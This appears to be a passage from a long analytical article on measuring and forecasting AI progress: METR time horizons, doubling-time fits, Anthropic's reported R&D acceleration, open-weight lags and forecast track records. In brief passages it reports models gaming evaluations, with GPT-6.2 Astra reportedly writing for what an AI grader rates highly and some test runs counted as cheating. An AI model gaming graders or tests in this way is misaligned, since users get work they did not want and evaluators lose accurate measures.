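| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

A later start date gives much faster growth on both suites. If horizons had followed a single exponential trend since 2019, every start date would give the same doubling time, apart from chance. The difference suggests that growth sped up, but later start dates also leave fewer data points. *metr time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR had already suggested a speed-up in its first study, based on only six data points.

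The agreement in the first row is partly artificial. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the line from 2019 uses those models' old horizons in both columns. Only the fits from 2023 and 2024 compare the two suites properly.

The new tasks made the trend steeper, even between the same two models. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old suite and 3.5 minutes on the new one, TH1.1. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 minutes on TH1.1. The two models came out 877 days apart. Between them, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite, or once every 188 days, and 5.9 times on TH1.1, or once every 148 days.

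METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. The new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak evidence that the two estimates agree, because the interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. The top of the curve also depends heavily on estimated task lengths, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

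A doubling on this scale may not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

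The leading systems crossed much of that easy stretch in 2024. METR put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at about 5 minutes on the new suite. Timothy B. Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, released that December, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. Both steps were eightfold gains, or three doublings, but the first took 218 days and the second took 342. This comparison is rough because the intervals around all three horizons are wide. Still, part of the very fast growth measured from 2024 may come from an easy part of the scale, and a fit starting at o1 would show slower growth.

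According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially on METR's suite of November 2026. The article gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, which means eightfold growth in a year. This doubling time falls between the figures in the 2023 and 2024 rows of the table.

### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, although many of the times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and doubling times.

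The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Including the uncertainty in human times made their intervals 14% wider, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes could become 26 or 138 minutes.

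These results are compatible, because an error of the same proportion at every task length leaves the doubling time unchanged. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days per doubling shifts the date when AI reaches any given horizon by about five months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. If this halved the measured length of tasks around Opus 4.5's horizon but didn't affect those around GPT-4o's, the horizon would really have doubled seven times in the 560 days between the two models instead of six, and the doubling time would be 80 days instead of 93. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. An AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, but the code is public, so others can look for mistakes.

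### Testing for a change of speed

The usual test for acceleration compares one straight line with two that meet at a break. In a formula, the two-line version is

F(t) = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ),

where τ (tau) is the date of the break. The slope is *b* before the break and *b* + *c* afterwards. The researcher tries many values of τ and keeps the one that fits best.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that progress sped up. For example, fitting Epoch's 13 records with a break at GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives slopes of 12.6 points a year before the break and 15.6 after it. That is an increase of almost a quarter, but the break reduces the squared error by only 14%. If the true trend were a single line with independent errors, an improvement in fit this large would occur by chance almost one time in four. The probability would be higher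 if someone had searched for the best break date, because each date tried is another chance to find a good fit by luck.

The evidence for an earlier break is better. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's time horizons showed a similar change, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch extended the ECI back to December 2021 to get a longer early period, although it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the earliest scores are too high, the early slope is too low and the acceleration looks larger than it was.

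The break came around the time reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a later analysis, Epoch AI split the record scores by type of model instead of by date and found that they rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

The slower figure hides a large change in the rate of progress among non-reasoning models. Their best score rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.19 to 126.51, then rose 11.1 points by February 2025, when GPT-4.5 reached 137.63. GPT-4's starting score has a 90% interval more than nine points wide, so the first year may not have been so flat. But if the pattern is real, progress among non-reasoning models also sped up, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its data can't show how non-reasoning models would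 have progressed after that.

### Whether Anthropic has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests for a more recent change in the rate of progress at Anthropic. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed staff. They measured capability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

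METR also drew on interviews and other internal evidence for its overall judgement. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it allows for faults in the measure.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) He adds that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in speed.

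A one-time jump in scores looks at first like a lasting change in how fast they rise. If a company normally gains 10 points a year and one breakthrough adds another 9, it gains 19 points that year, or 1.9 times the usual rate, then returns to 10 the next year. Only later results can distinguish the two, and here those results come from the unreleased models. The three newest finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026.

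A chart that includes unreleased models needs to date every model by the same event. Suppose a company's best score rises 10 points a year, and the company releases each model three months after training it. If the chart dates the first model by its release and the last by the end of its training, a 10-point gain that took 12 months appears to have taken nine, which makes the rate 13.3 points a year. Dating every model by the end of training would prevent this error.

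A single company's series can also speed up because the company is catching up with rivals who have already shown what is possible. Epoch's table allows a rough check with public models. Anthropic had the best model of any company in February 2024 and again in June 2026, but fell behind in between.

| Best ECI score | 29 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Points a year, first period | Points a year, second period | Ratio |
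|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 126.51 | 146.93 | 162.48 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Any company | 126.51 | 150.00 | 162.48 | 14.8 | 18.0 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's speed rose by a factor of 1.7, while the frontier's rose by a factor of only 1.2. About 3 of the 15.6 points that Anthropic gained in the second period closed the gap with OpenAI. The speeds are measured end to end and stop on the day of a record, so they probably overstate the recent speed in both rows. Catching up seems to explain part of Anthropic's acceleration on public models, but it is a weaker explanation for gains that came after Anthropic took the lead.

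Faster progress can also come from greater inputs. METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

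Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to be helping. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old growth and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
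2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, the effective amount of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much in total.
4. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

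The close match between the last two numbers is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation relies on several uncertain assumptions and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Research agents also need computing power, so "help from AI" is partly another rising input. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

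METR has its own reservations. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The ratio of 1.9 also depends on a point near the top of the AECI representing as much progress as a point lower down.

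Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold.

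### How far one group is behind another

The vertical distance between two frontier series is a gap in points. The horizontal distance is a lag in time, which is often easier to interpret. If a follower reaches score *s* on date *t*, its lag is

L = t − (the first date on which the leader scored *s* or more).

The next table applies this to selected open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and compares them with closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. The scores and dates come from Epoch AI.

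| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 128.97 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.72 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6 November 2025 | 146.11 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 204 days |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
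| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 133 days |

The lag is about one month in the first two rows and between four and seven months in the others. Small differences in score can change the lag a lot because the leading series rises in steps. GPT-4o scored 128.80 in May 2024, 0.17 points below Llama 3.1-405B. If Llama had scored slightly lower, its lag would have been 71 days instead of 33.

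Uncertainty in the scores matters even more. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.74 to 159.70. Closed models had reached the bottom of that interval 217 days earlier and the top only 84 days earlier. Their scores are uncertain too, so the full range is probably wider than 84 to 217 days.

These lags apply to the day of release. Until another open-weight model beats Kimi K3, the open series falls another day behind every day. By 1 September 2026, 180 days had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro first exceeded Kimi K3's score. Calculating lags only on release days therefore understates how far behind the best open-weight model usually is.

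The lag has the advantage of not depending on the units. Stretching the upper part of the ECI would change the gap in points between Kimi K3 and the leader, but GPT-5.4 Pro would still be the first closed model to match Kimi K3. Dividing the gap in points by the leader's speed loses this advantage. Kimi K3 was 5.15 points behind Claude Fable 5 on the day it came out. At 14.2 points a year, that is 132 days, almost the same as the lag in the table. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the same method gives 108 days instead of 204, because the closed series rose only about 3 points in the months after o3, which was unusually slow.

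The lag can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. If the followers stay 5 points behind the leaders while both groups speed up from 6 points a year to 14, the lag falls from ten months to just over four.

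## Forecasting from the series

Forecasters working from a frontier series have to assume that some past pattern will continue: the speed of the rise, the shape of the curve, or the relation between a general index and one suite. They can also ask a panel to weigh all of these together.

### Extending a straight line

The simplest method is to extend the line through past records. This works badly on plain percentages. If the best-known score on ARC-AGI-2 had kept rising after February 2026 at the same rate as in the previous nine months, it would have reached 166% by November. On a log-odds scale, the same extension gives 99.9%. The actual record was 95.8%. The log-odds forecast missed by only 4 points, but it implied that the best system would fail one puzzle in a thousand, when it failed one in 24.

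Time horizons have no ceiling, so a forecaster can extend their logarithm directly. If the horizon is *h₀* today and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/D).

The post *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time for the whole series with its estimate of about three and a half months for recent models. Either can be used to project forward from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon doubles 12/7 ≈ 1.71 times in a year. It therefore grows by a factor of 2^1.71 ≈ 3.28, to about 1,050 minutes, or 17.5 hours. The other results are calculated the same way.

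| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 1 |
| After one year | 17.5 hours | 57 hours | 3.3 |
| After two years | 57 hours | 618 hours | 10.8 |

The slower trend takes two years to reach what the faster one reaches in one. By contrast, if Opus 4.5's true horizon was half the estimate, every later figure would also be halved, but the error would stay at a factor of two. The starting value therefore matters more than the doubling time in short forecasts and less in long ones.

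Solving the formula for the date gives t = D · log₂(h/h₀). A working month of about 167 hours is five doublings above 320 minutes. The faster trend reaches that length around May 2027 and the slower one around October 2028.

METR's figures from November 2026 are closer to the faster trend. Faisal, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. For that date, the slower trend gives a horizon of 13 hours and the faster trend gives 34. Astra's horizon was about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR measured Astra on a newer suite.

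### Fitting an S-curve

For a score with a maximum, forecasters usually fit an S-curve:

y = L · σ(k · (t − m)).

Here *L* is the ceiling, *m* is the midpoint (the date when the score reaches half the ceiling), and *k* is the steepness. Early scores give very little information about *L* and *m* separately. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly L · e^(k(t − m)), so halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint earlier by 0.69/k leaves it nearly unchanged.

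The next table has two invented curves that match in years 0 and 2. One has a ceiling of 100% and its midpoint in year 4. The other has a ceiling of 50% and its midpoint shortly after year 3.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| Ceiling of 50% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 11.9% | 23.8% | 36.2% | 47.8% |

In the first three columns, the curves differ by at most 0.2 points. On a suite of 120 tasks, the standard error of a score near 5% is about 2 points, so nobody could tell the curves apart in year 2, although they are 40 points apart by year 6.

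Many forecasters avoid the problem by assuming a ceiling. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 100% for every suite except RE-Bench, where a score of 1 equals the expert baseline and a system can do better. For RE-Bench, the paper uses a ceiling of 1.67, based on the builders' estimate of the best achievable performance. An assumed ceiling makes the forecast look more certain than it is. If a third of a suite's answer keys are wrong, for instance, a curve that heads for 100% will overshoot the actual scores even if ability grows as predicted.

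### Predicting a general index first

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting a benchmark score. Each starts from one of two inputs, the model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The one-step methods fit an S-curve from the input straight to the score. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability, *z*, with a straight line, and then convert it into a score, *y*, with an S-curve:

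z = c · t + d, and then y = σ(e · z + f).

The two measures tried for *z* were a model's chess-style Elo rating on Chatbot Arena and PC-1, a weighted sum of benchmark scores calculated as in Krakauer's study.

If *t* is the release date, the two steps together still produce an S-curve over time, so any improvement over the one-step methods has to come from the data. The one-step methods use only the few models that set records. The two-step methods fit the S-curve to every model, because the researchers expected weak and strong models to follow the same relation between general ability and score.

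They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for the record-setting models, in percentage points.

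| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

With the release date as input, predicting PC-1 first cut the error by about a third. An extra step doesn't always help, though, since the route from compute through Elo was the worst of the six. In a separate test on all models, the researchers predicted scores from each model's actual PC-1, and the error was still 6.8 points. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from converting general ability into a score on a particular benchmark, and a perfect forecast of PC-1 would not remove it.

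The back-test covers short periods, some as brief as two months, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead. Most of the models also predate reasoning models, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low.

The same two steps can turn an ECI forecast into a time-horizon forecast. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. If the relationship between ECI points and doublings changes as models specialise, this forecast will be wrong even if the ECI stays on trend.

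### Asking a panel

A panel of forecasters can use information that isn't in the series, such as planned models, spending and known faults in the tasks. The organiser usually asks each forecaster for a median and a range, then takes the median of the answers.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran an early contest of this kind in 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% that month. On a log-odds scale, the score rose almost four times as much as they had predicted. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they had predicted on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

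### How later forecasts fared

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the best measured horizon was about five hours, and that the long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up.

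Cotra's range covered a narrow span of growth rates. Going from five hours in November 2025 to 15 hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling time of about eight months, and going to 40 hours requires one of 4.4 months. METR's fit to models from 2024 onwards, published two weeks after her forecast, gave a doubling time of 89 days, well below that range. By March 2026, after METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

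The time horizon of one working week that METR reported in November is about equal to her 80th percentile from January and well below her guess from March. Her January median was too low, and her March guess now looks too high, although the year isn't over and METR changed its task suite in between.

The median forecast among experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute was that the best 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR's chart was already close to that in May, when it included Claude Mythos Preview. Naam puts that model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours.

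Forecasts of AI's effect on research have also been too low. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic in October. *METR Time Horizons* had suggested that AI might double the speed of companies' research once horizons reached about six months. If METR is right about Anthropic, the doubling came when horizons were about a week.

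The best-known forecasts that proved too high come from AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares two of its figures with results from August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5. The scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, and the best score was about 75%. It also included a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. One commenter read an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 from that curve, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes.

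Systems later passed both marks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was still 80.9% in February 2026, so the 85% came at least six months late. Mythos Preview reached the 4-hour horizon only a few months late. The scenario's later figures are further off. According to Naam, its chart implied that systems would by now complete tasks that take people months. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of one working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours.

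| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| AI 2027: SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | about 75% |
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cotra in January: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |
| Cotra in March: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | over 100 hours | about 40 hours by November |
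| Forecasting Research Institute: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | about 4 hours by May |

The forecast by Pimpale and colleagues missed by less than the typical error in their back-test. They also predicted when the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90%. Their best guess was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic's score of 93.9% came within that period.

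The largest errors in forecasts of percentage scores were on MATH, where scores were near the bottom of the scale, and SWE-bench Verified, where they were near the top. Near the bottom, a small error in the midpoint of an S-curve can change the predicted score for the next year by tens of points. Faulty tests probably helped hold SWE-bench Verified scores around 80%. These forecasts are ones that people remember or chose to revisit, so they cannot show how often forecasters in general predict too high or too low.

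### Writing a question that can be resolved

Vague wording can reverse the answer to a forecast question. One example would be "Will METR estimate a 50% horizon above 14 hours for any model by the end of February 2026?" The answer would have changed from yes to no on 3 March, three days after the deadline, when METR corrected Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.

GPT-5's horizon does not exceed three hours on METR's original suite, but it does on the larger one that replaced it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer to a forecasting question with any threshold between 12 and 70 hours depends on how cheating is treated.

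A forecast can depend as much on which scores are included in the series as on the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness used by Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2% with the best public harness. They therefore made two forecasts, expecting a score of 90% around March 2026 with the best available harness and in January 2028 with the simple one.

Here is an example of a question with these choices settled: "Will any model that the public can use by 31 December 2027 have a 50% time horizon of at least 400 hours?" From 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of seven months leads to about 190 hours by that date, and one of 3.6 months leads to about 850. The threshold is roughly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, so the answer would help to tell the two trends apart. The rules could read:

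1. The horizon is METR's central estimate on TH2, the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced on 20 November 2026. Cheating runs count as failures.
2. METR must publish the estimate by 31 March 2028.
3. If METR gives only a lower bound, the answer is yes when the bound is at least 400 hours.
4. Corrections count if METR publishes them by 31 March 2028. Later ones do not reopen the question.
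5. If METR replaces the suite, estimates on the new one count only if METR has also retested GPT-6 Astra on it. The threshold then becomes ten times Astra's new horizon.
6. If METR publishes no estimate for any model released in the second half of 2027, or if the available estimates leave the answer unclear, the question is void.

The second rule allows three months because METR may take time to measure a new model. The fifth rule keeps the size of the required improvement fixed, since 400 hours is ten times Astra's approximate horizon today. Without it, the answer could depend on whether the tasks became harder or easier.

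Voiding a question when its suite is retired tends to remove the cases in which progress was fast, because testers often retire a suite when systems have become too good for it. Counting lower bounds reduces this bias. Cotra's January forecast shows the need for this, because even her median of 24 hours was above the 16 hours at which METR later called its suite unreliable.

### Whether the trend will hold

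The most specific argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the fast growth since 2024 to companies scaling it up from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of a company's computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total, which has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. If a company spends a tenth of its compute on reinforcement learning and multiplies that amount by ten every year, while the total grows 3.5-fold, reinforcement learning will use all of the compute in a little over two years. The post forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

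The post argues that companies also can't keep scaling total computing power at this rate much beyond 2030, because doing so would cost trillions of dollars. A slowdown would not undo past gains. Two years at the faster rate leave horizons about ten times as long as the slower trend would have, and if seven-month doublings resumed, they would start from that higher level.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, doubts that the past curve is much help in predicting the future one. He thinks much of the recent gain came from adding tools, such as code interpreters and better harnesses, to language models, so spending more on the models alone may not sustain it. He also objects to the 50% standard. Growth may depend on the standard chosen. In February, a reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that on the 80% chart, Opus 4.6 lay roughly on the existing straight line, without the jump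 that had caused excitement on the 50% chart.

The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now helps to develop AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better models do more research work.
2. More research work adds to the total research effort, provided that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold it back.
3. More research effort produces better models.

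He thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic is strong evidence for the first stage but weaker evidence for the second. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a lack of compute blocks any gain from extra labour, but a compute shortage could still limit gains later. Some algorithmic improvements may also emerge only in larger training runs, which extra researchers can't replace. For the third stage, he notes that part of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected.

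METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its view several times while working and has little confidence in the conclusion. METR also thought that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

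Several forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward after the assessment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway improvement of AI by AI, seems likely in 2027 "after all". Because of Anthropic's redactions, most people who revised their forecasts could not see the data themselves and relied on METR's judgement of it.

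Cotra's March post gives another reason horizons could start to grow faster. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller pieces. Systems that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing up the work. She doubts this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

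In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that small changes in acceleration can move forecast dates a lot. The table shows how the horizon grows from an initial doubling time of 3.6 months if each doubling takes the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 20% less.

| Each doubling takes | Growth after 12 months | Growth after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 10 times | 100 times |
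| 10% less time | 14 times | about 1,400 times |
| 20% less time | 30 times | no finite value |

In the last row, the doubling times add up to 3.6/0.2 = 18 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after 18 months, which no real system could reach. The first two rows differ by only half a doubling after a year, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model such as Opus 4.6. A forecaster could therefore watch a year of new results and still not know which of those two curves AI was following.

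## What a rising best score says about ability outside the tasks

The best-known score on a suite of software tasks can rise without AI systems becoming better at software work in general, although people usually follow such scores for what they suggest about other work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018, language models beat people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. In March 2026, the best-known score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 84.6%, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3, the same foundation's new interactive games, was 0.50%. Systems had mastered the games by November, but the puzzle score in March did not indicate how badly they would do on them at the time.

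A claim about AI's level of ability, such as "AI can do week-long software jobs", is easier to undermine than a claim about growth, such as "the length of job that AI can do doubles every four months". When scores exaggerate ability outside the tasks, the growth rate is wrong only if the exaggeration changes over time. The same is true of errors in human task times.

### Training for the test, and leaked answers

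Developers can prepare a model for a suite without seeing its tasks, by training it on others in the same format. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes do this in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications. The earlier experiment in which Chatbot Arena data doubled a small model's win rate, but not its general knowledge, is direct evidence that this can happen. Marcus calls such training "benchmarkmaxxing" and expects its benefits to run out.

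GPT-6.2 Astra may be a more recent case. It scores close to the best models on Artificial Analysis' index, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that most of the user feedback he collected was negative. He thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. His sample was not random, though, and some of the complaints are about how pleasant the model is to work with, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted needs improvement.

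Training on the kind of task in a suite is not always a fault, since a model that practises thousands of programming problems may become a better programmer. It matters how far the gain extends beyond the suite, and in mathematics it has extended a long way. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If the proof holds, it is strong evidence that rising scores in mathematics reflected a real ability, because no developer could have trained a model on the answer. But mathematics is a favourable case, since a computer can check a proof both during training and afterwards.

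Leaked answers raise a score without any such benefit. Suppose that a system can really solve a share *a* of the tasks and has memorised the answers to a share *ℓ*, spread evenly over the tasks it can and can't solve. Its score is then

s = a + ℓ · (1 − a).

A system that can solve 60% of the tasks scores 60% if it has memorised none of the answers and 68% if it has memorised a fifth of them. If each new model has memorised more than the last, the best score rises even when ability stays the same. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found models that could reproduce some of the original bug fixes, so this is a real risk for suites made from public code.

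METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished to prevent leaks. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), an otherwise very critical article, Marcus praises how carefully METR assembled the tasks. Secrecy doesn't prevent training on similar tasks, which may affect METR's results more than leaks do, since every major developer trains its models to write software.

### Tasks that a program can score

Lee explains that much real work doesn't come as separate tasks that a program can check. One job depends on another, colleagues have to agree on what needs doing, and the goal may change halfway through. They may also disagree about whether the finished work is any good. Witkin quotes several differences METR listed between its original tasks and real ones. METR's tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

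Epoch AI gives the example of AI research, where a suite can include a task like fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model, but not one like coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of tasks from a range of occupations, to be closer to paid work. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark's release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted, and Epoch AI concluded that GDPval was falling short as an early sign of automation. The muted effects are weaker evidence against the benchmark than they seem, because even a real gain in ability can affect the economy slowly. Bengio and colleagues note that people need time to fit AI into their work.

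METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear feedback. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the others. Even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same holds for work that only a person can judge.

The companies' training methods are a reason to expect ability to grow unevenly across tasks. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check answers and so easily supply millions of rewards. Newsroom America notes that it is much harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. According to Infobae, METR warned for a similar reason that its estimate for Anthropic may exaggerate the real improvement.

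### METR's judgement tasks

The full title of the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Besides software tasks, METR gave models two kinds of work that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

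The models produced no useful designs, which is a clear failure but gives little information about how far they are from succeeding. If METR had scored 20 designs, for example, 20 failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. A score of zero also can't show whether this year's designs were better than last year's. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the result.

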